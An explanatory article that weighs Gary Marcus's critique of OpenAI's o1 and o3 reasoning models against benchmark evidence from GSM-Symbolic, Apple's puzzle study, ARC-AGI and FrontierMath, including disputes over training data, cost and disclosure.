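# Gary Marcus's case that o1 and o3 left the core limits of deep learning intact

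## The limits Marcus described, and the response to o1

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of deep learning. Deep learning trains large artificial neural networks on examples, and nearly all current AI is based on it. Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and he has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks need explicit rules and symbols alongside them. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a first version of o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. Many people thought the two models refuted Marcus. He disagreed, and much of the dispute is about what he had originally claimed.

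### How o1 and o3 work

An ordinary large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and it starts answering a question immediately. A reasoning model such as o1 or o3 goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a problem many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. The model learns to produce a "chain of thought", a long series of intermediate steps with false starts and corrections, before it answers.

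OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each. OpenAI did not disclose most of its method. *o1 a technical primer*, a reconstruction from public statements, concludes that training makes the model better at searching within its own written steps, without a separate search program.

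### What Marcus claimed in 2022 and in 2024

In his widely quoted 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus mainly criticized scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models predict text better, along a smooth mathematical curve, as their size, data and computing power grow. Some in the field concluded that growth alone would lead to general intelligence. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so better prediction is little evidence of better comprehension. He added that these "scaling laws" are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also pointed to early research in which larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

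The essay's text is more careful than its title. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" nearing diminishing returns. He did not forecast an end to progress, and he expressed "some optimism about AI" because researchers were returning to hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, now usually called neurosymbolic AI. Communications of the ACM later printed his explanation that the essay was about why scaling would not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Still, readers had some reason to take the title at face value, because Marcus also wrote that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, which is a claim about the method and not just about scaling it up.

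In November 2024, Marcus announced in his newsletter post *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. He restated his 2022 thesis in its now usual form: pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power without fundamental changes of architecture, would not solve "hallucinations or abstraction". (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The evidence for the headline was thin. The investor Marc Andreessen had remarked on a podcast that more chips were no longer producing more intelligence, and Amir Efrati of the trade publication The Information had written that improvements were slowing with OpenAI's unreleased Orion model. The next day, in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, Marcus wrote that a second company was said to have the same problem, but he called this "obviously just a rumor".

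None of this was a measurement, and it concerned the older kind of scaling, whereas o1, by then two months old, drew its gains from another source. Marcus (2025) took up that point three months later in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a column for Fortune. He granted that extra computation at answering time was "the next big thing" and would help with some problems, but he expected it to fall short outside fields like mathematics and coding.

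### The argument underneath

Marcus's case against scaling rests on an older argument, which he dates to 1998 in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, a Guardian column from June 2025. Neural networks generalise well to new cases that resemble their training data, but they tend to fail on cases that differ from it in kind, which researchers call out-of-distribution cases. Marcus gives the example of a network he trained on a very simple equation using only even numbers. It handled even numbers it had not seen before, but failed when the answer was odd.

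Binary notation shows how that can happen. Suppose a network is trained on the rule "the output equals the input" with the examples 2 (0010), 4 (0100) and 12 (1100). Every training answer ends in 0, so a network that has learnt to copy the first three digits and always write 0 at the end gets them all right. It will also get 10 (1010) right, which was not in the training set, but for 7 (0111) it returns 6 (0110). A one-line program that returns x works for any number because it operates on a variable, not on resemblance to past cases. Training the network on more even numbers would not help, and adding odd numbers would help only by bringing the missing cases inside the training distribution.

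Anyone can see where a toy network's training data ends. A modern language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, and outsiders do not know what else its developer has added. This makes Marcus's claim hard to confirm or refute, because a model may succeed at a task only because its training data included something similar, and it may fail for a more ordinary reason than the one Marcus gives.

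### Marcus on o1

The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model* collected Marcus's first remarks the day after the release. He called the model "impressive" but not a breakthrough towards general AI. He complained that OpenAI had explained too little about how the model worked and had published incomplete benchmark results. He also thought it "HIGHLY speculative" that a system that does well in seconds would do amazing things if left to run for a month.

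Marcus made a more important point in a newsletter post soon afterwards. He wrote that the new system appeared to depend heavily on synthetic data (training examples that a program or model generates), which may be easier to produce in some fields than in others. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained o1. OpenAI's own figures are compatible with his guess, though they don't show why the gains were uneven. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, the early version, for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some writing tasks.

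In the same post, Marcus emphasised a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had introduced o1 as "still flawed, still limited" and as more impressive on first use than later. Marcus presented this as Altman coming to agree with him, and as almost exactly what he had predicted for GPT-4 in December 2022. The remark is weak evidence, because a developer can admit that a product has flaws without agreeing about their cause, and Altman's words, as Marcus quoted them, do not mention generalisation.

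### GSM-Symbolic

Marcus supported his generalisation argument with two studies by researchers at Apple. The first, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), appeared a month after o1. It drew on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems that may have been in many models' training data. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Some variants had extra steps, and another, called NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In the published example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

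The team tested 25 models. Four of them show the range (percentage of correct answers):

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (small, open) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. Marcus agreed in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, tied the result to his work of 1998 and 2001, and added that "even o1" gets worse at multiplication as the numbers grow. For the o1 models, the table supports only part of this. Changing the names and numbers barely affected their scores, and o1-preview held up well on longer problems. But adding an irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by almost 19 points and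 GPT-4o's by 32.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that many of the reported differences were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in the revised paper that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation is meaningful. They conceded that under their critics' assumptions the drops from the original questions to the reworded ones are not significant. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a later re-analysis of 20 open models, also found many of the drops statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset, although it identified some specific failure modes. A fall from 96 to 77, however, is too large to be due to chance.

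The other objection concerns that drop in accuracy. Apple did not release the NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. Accuracy dropped much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the added clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which was not statistically significant. This was also true of GPT-4o, which was in the original study, so improvements in newer models cannot alone explain the result. Many of the clauses were ambiguous, and a sensible reader might have used them.

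That seems to explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it. The remaining questions may have been easier than Apple's, and a different model doing the sorting kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Some of the published errors are also hard to excuse. For example, o1-preview was asked what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

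Later models do better on similar tests. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on high-school mathematics problems that had been reworded without changing their content. Small models' scores fell by 9 to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable. The GSM-Symbolic figures are best read as results for 2024 models.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), looked specifically at reasoning models. Instead of exam questions, it used four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move,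 and a simulator checked the list. The team tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 (plus a smaller model derived from it) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size. They did not test o1 or the full o3.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. In his Guardian column, Marcus said these results amplified his 1998 argument. He acknowledged a "loose end", that many people also fail at eight discs, but replied that we build computers to do better than that.

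Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a small boat, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat Apple specified, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of the full list of moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Marcus used this to dismiss the rebuttals in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

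Marcus was too quick. Lawrence Chan's serious reply, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), also pointed out that some River Crossing cases were unsolvable. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes this too, and the Apple team dropped those cases from its revised version. Chan also reran the Hanoi test. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through it. That would explain the shorter chains of thought. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise blamed the experiment's set-up for much of the collapse.

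But length limits do not explain everything. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight discs need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that at eight discs the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. Accumulated error is a more plausible explanation. A model that gets each move right with probability p gets T moves right in a row with probability p^T, so at 99% accuracy per move it would finish five discs 73% of the time, seven discs 28% and eight discs 8%. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Such an error rate is a real weakness, but it is different from an inability to generalise.

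The result that helps Marcus most has received less attention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct Hanoi moves, but it failed after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Lawsen answers that each Hanoi move is almost forced, whereas other puzzles require search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that there is very little to search at this size, and suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so they seldom appeared in the models' training data. Marcus's argument predicts this pattern, though nobody outside the companies can check the training data. Marcus now says that networks handle unfamiliar cases better than in 1998 "to some extent", but that such cases remain "the core challenge".

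Chan and Shojaee's team at Apple also disagree about whether such a test should allow tools. The Apple team ruled them out, comparing the puzzles to a math exam in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Chan, who admits to almost certainly being unable to write out 1,023 Hanoi moves by hand without errors, says the intelligent response is to write a program, which the models could already do.

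## The ARC result, its training data and its cost

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. The headline results were its scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a solver adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so a high score seemed to directly contradict Marcus's claim that neural networks fail on unfamiliar cases. Marcus replied in two newsletter posts over the next few days.

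### The test and the December 2024 scores

In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) describes a puzzle that o3 failed, in which the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle the line crosses.

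Chollet's 1,000 tasks fall into four sets, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). The 400 public training tasks are fairly easy, and developers can check their progress on 400 harder public evaluation tasks. Another 100 are fully private, and a program must run offline on the organisers' servers to attempt them. Commercial models such as o3 run only on their owners' computers, so the organisers made a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks for them. OpenAI's servers received those tasks when earlier OpenAI models took the test, although nobody has shown that the company trained on them.

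Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop run ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test and that scored o3 on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks with six attempts at each, within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. With 1,024 attempts at each task and about 172 times the computing power, it solved 87.5%. As Mitchell understands it, o3's final answer was the one that came up most often. GPT-4o had scored 5%. An early estimate based on the easier training tasks put average human accuracy at about 85%, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who attempted the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

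### Marcus's objections

OpenAI trained the version of o3 that took the test on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize disclosed this in its report, but Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that the livestream had not made it clear. He wrote that an ordinary viewer might think the model had taken the test without preparation, as a person would. He added that Sam Altman had increased the confusion by suggesting that OpenAI had not targeted the test.

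ARC's training set is meant for training, and Marcus accepted that the test was "legit relative to the test's rules". OpenAI staff said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training mix and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning for the test. Memorising 300 solutions would not have been enough, because the evaluation tasks have different rules and are harder.

Still, practice can teach a model how the grids work and what kinds of rules the puzzles tend to use. Mitchell had liked ARC partly because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on it. The "tiny fraction" reply doesn't settle how much the practice helped, because a reasoning model can attempt the same puzzle many times during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not explained how it used the 300 tasks.

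Testing the same model without the ARC training would have settled the question. Marcus, crediting the scientist Adan Becerra, pointed out that nobody had run this test. Chollet publicly agreed that it should have been done, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it did not know how much of the score was due to ARC data. This is Marcus's best point about the demonstration, and none of the replies answers it.

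Marcus also objected that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs left out rival results, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that he placed about halfway between o1 and o3. He was right that these omissions exaggerated o3's lead over other systems. The best entries in the 2024 ARC Prize contest had reached about 55% on the private set, and ARC Prize noted that a large combination of contest programs could reach 81%. But people had built those programs for ARC, often generating extra puzzles to train them on or retraining the model for each test puzzle. o3 was a general-purpose model, so GPT-4o's 5% is the more informative comparison.

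Marcus's last objection was that passing ARC is at most necessary for AGI and certainly not sufficient, since the test does not measure things like factual accuracy and common sense. Chollet, who designed the test, had already said much the same, so Marcus was disagreeing here with o3's more enthusiastic admirers. Chollet wrote that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy tasks, and he predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test.

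Chollet and Marcus disagreed about what o3 had achieved. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" because o3 seemed able to recombine what it knew into a new procedure for each puzzle. Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, called the ARC score impressive but saw no sign that the old problem of generalisation had been "remotely solved". He suspected that o3 would do well where a developer can generate many practice problems in advance, and ARC puzzles are predictable enough for that. Chollet, however, said that as far as he could tell OpenAI had not generated any synthetic ARC puzzles. Much of the disagreement is about whether a new rule in a familiar format counts as an unfamiliar case. Chollet agreed with Marcus about scaling, and wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have got these results from GPT-4.

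### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard because answers to easier tasks tended to come back first.

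In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus put the best stable score at 56% and said he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the fraudulent blood-testing company. He added that 56% was arguably worse than the 61% the MIT group reported in November 2024, "if the measures are the same".

The MIT group scored 61% on the public evaluation set, while ARC Prize retested o3 on the semi-private set, which seems to be harder. In December, o3 had scored four to seven points lower on it than on the public set. ARC Prize's published score for the released model was 53%, not 56%, counting seven unanswered tasks as wrong.

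OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one demonstrated in December, tuned for chat and products and with less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. A lower score from this model does not show that the December measurement, which ARC Prize made itself, was wrong. Marcus had a stronger case when he said that none of the models OpenAI had released under the o3 name could reliably do what viewers had seen in December.

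The retest is also the closest available substitute for the missing experiment. Without direct ARC training, and with less computing power, o3 scored 41% to 53%, against GPT-4o's 5%. This suggests most of the improvement over GPT-4o did not depend on the 300 practice tasks. The retest can't separate the effects of practice and computing power on the remaining gap, from 53% to 76%, because OpenAI had changed both.

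### What the answers cost

Marcus called o3 "insanely expensive". He relayed one estimate that each call might cost $1,000, and another that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

ARC Prize at first gave a price only for the cheaper setting. Willison recorded it as $6,677 for the 400 public evaluation tasks, or about $17 each. If cost rises in line with computing power, multiplying by 172 gives about $2,900 a task for the expensive setting. This estimate is rough, because token counts published by ARC Prize show that the expensive setting used 170 times as many tokens as the cheaper one on the semi-private tasks but only 86 times as many on the public ones.

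OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so all these figures borrow the price of another model. ARC Prize has changed its choice twice. Applying each price to the token counts for the semi-private set gives the following costs per task:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Six attempts (75.7%) | 1,024 attempts (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, as for o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, as for o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
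| December 2025, as for o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task. On its latest estimate, the cheaper setting cost about five times as much as a person and the expensive one about 900 times as much. Marcus's factor of 1,000 was therefore close for the expensive setting, though his figure of $1,000 a call was too low if a call means a whole task. But he described the product of the industry's enormous spending as "something 1000 times more expensive than average humans", even though most of the advance had come at the cheaper setting. The expensive setting used 172 times as much computing power and added only 12 percentage points.

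Chollet expected the cost to fall quickly, and it did. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro had cost about eleven dollars a task for a similar score. Performance for the price also improved on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that ARC Prize launched in March 2025. The released o3 scored 2.9% on it at $2.52 a task. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and the winning contest program scored 24% at 20 cents.

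### Later scores and the training objection

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format but combines several rules in one puzzle. Every task was solved by at least two members of the public with no training. Chollet and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

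That rise shows that the puzzles were not beyond models of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how much practice contributed, because the format was no longer new to them. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The organisers concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They believed this was raising scores on both versions of the test, though they could not tell by how much or whether developers had done it on purpose.

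Specialised programs have also scored well on ARC. In 2025 a network with only 7 million parameters, far smaller than a large language model, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than the released o3 at its low setting. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with programs that run offline, the best of them reaching 91.25%. Neither leaked questions nor broad intelligence can explain those scores. They support Marcus's view that a high ARC score is not sufficient for AGI, and they cast some doubt on whether the test measures general ability at all once people have had time to work on it.

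ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, changed the format completely. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can complete all of them. The models' scores were:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
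| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first figure is from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), which notes that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By then models had made large gains on the grid puzzles, but almost none of that ability showed up in the games, as Marcus's argument predicts.

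However, part of the failure came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense a long history when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because any customer can use them and they were not developed for this test. He ruled out setups designed around the benchmark.

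The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 95% on the public games without retraining. Its earlier low score therefore did not come from an inability to work out the rules, although people had supplied the method for doing so.

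GPT-6 Astra did not need that help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The scored games are not public and each works differently, so remembering other games would not have been enough. OpenAI may still have trained the model on the public games or on imitations of them. Chollet had expected leading models to master the test in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it, and Astra took about six months. Outsiders cannot tell whether faster general progress or more direct targeting explains the difference.

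If there was such practice, it must have taught the model how to explore a strange game and discover its rules, which is more useful than a stock of familiar rules. That is much closer to what Marcus said was missing than anything o3 showed in 2024. The skill may not carry over to situations that do not resemble a small, predictable game. In her discussion of o3, Mitchell described a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

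The cost objection also still holds in a weaker form. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, or at most about $18 an attempt. The same money would have paid for over 1,000 human attempts, and ARC Prize had planned only hundreds of games for the whole test.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the score "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability would be. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize did not claim AGI either, and noted that its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

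## FrontierMath, and whether success in mathematics carries over

The other headline result of the December 2024 livestream was o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI had announced the month before. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not be trained on them, and chose problems whose answers, usually numbers, a program can check. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of them, and OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25%. Marcus soon came to distrust the score, but his more lasting objection was that even real success in mathematics might not carry over to anything else.

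### Who paid for the test

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but few people outside OpenAI and Epoch AI knew it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, according to Epoch's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch asked before it announced the test in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 livestream. On 20 December it added a line to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. An Epoch contractor using the pseudonym meemi estimated that this was about seven hours before the livestream.

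The new line did not mention that OpenAI also had the problems. In January, meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had made them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

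Epoch's statement said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch was withholding those solutions so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen. It was still finishing this held-out set, so nobody had used it to check the December score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

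Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific point of view. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and how much of a competitive advantage they had given it. Marcus also asked whether OpenAI had trained on the FrontierMath problems, directly or indirectly, and whether it had used them to generate similar ones.

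Marcus was right about the funding and the access, which OpenAI should have disclosed when it presented the score. But nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all", though outsiders have only the company's word for this. If true, his statement also rules out keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test, which a developer can do without training on it. After McAleese's statement, meemi withdrew an earlier rumour that OpenAI had used the problems in this way, and noted that there had been little time to do so before o3 appeared.

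### The later scores

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could run Python code. Epoch tested the same model and got 11%. Marcus called this "a very bad look". Epoch then tested the released o3 and published the result on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* put the score closer to 10% than 25%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around o3-mini, or more computing power. Glazer later said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than customers could, and that the model had used the time to catch its own mistakes. That sounds more like solving problems than remembering answers. Dataconomy notes that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed o3's 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI had also published a lower score matching Epoch's.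 The released o3 was a different model from the one in the demonstration, as the ARC retest had already shown. Customers could not get the 25% performance from the product, but none of this suggests that the figure was false.

It was also unclear what a score of 25% meant. Glazer had expected a model that good to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former Olympiad silver medallist, reports that o3-mini was nowhere near that level. The model repeatedly failed a problem about a jumping grasshopper that five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades had solved. The essay's explanation is that Olympiad problems require proofs, while FrontierMath problems require a number or a similar object, and problems of that kind often need less creativity. Marcus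 made a related point in April 2025, noting that models had struggled with brand-new problems from the USA Math Olympiad. At that time, skill with checkable answers had not carried over even to another part of mathematics, writing proofs.

Scores on FrontierMath then rose much faster than most forecasters expected. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Part of the increase may be due to repairs to the test, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems, but this matters less now because models have since solved many problems that nobody had an answer to.

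### Why mathematics might be a special case

Marcus's deeper argument accepts that the progress in mathematics is real, but holds that a model may improve greatly at mathematics without improving much elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can do this by checking a numerical answer, running a test or verifying a proof. A developer can therefore generate huge numbers of practice problems and reward the model's successes without paying anyone to mark them. That supply of practice does not exist in fields without such a checker.

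Marcus dates this prediction to a post on X from 20 December 2024, the day of the demonstration. In his newsletter the next day, he wrote that o3 might not work where developers can't mass-produce practice problems. He said he had seen "zero evidence" in the livestream that o3 could work reliably in open-ended domains, and no real attempt to test whether it could.

Few people would dispute the early steps of the argument, which concern how developers train these models, but the conclusion is less secure. A model that practises on mathematics may learn habits useful elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing an error and starting again. Developers may also find other ways to score attempts, for instance by having people or other models grade them. The argument shows that gains in mathematics need not spread to other fields, and only evidence from those fields can show whether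 they do.

Marcus had no such evidence in December 2024, so he relied on the product's name. If o3 were robust across most kinds of problems, he wrote, OpenAI "would have called it GPT-5", and he considered the name a strong hint that o3's scope was limited. The hint is weak because a company may choose a name for many reasons unrelated to what a model can do. OpenAI had started a separate series of names for its reasoning models, and it skipped "o2" because a telecom company had the trademark.

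### Marcus on the results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematics by an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) replied that the company had explained almost nothing about how it got them. It had not described the model's architecture or training, how often the model failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Without this information, he wrote, it was unclear whether the system was a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with "no generality whatsoever".

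This was a fair complaint, and others had made it too. In August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A failure rate would show how dependable the method is, though it wouldn't make the successful proofs any less correct.

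On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with help from the company's model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof was 250,000 pages long, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in it. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building, and medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable.

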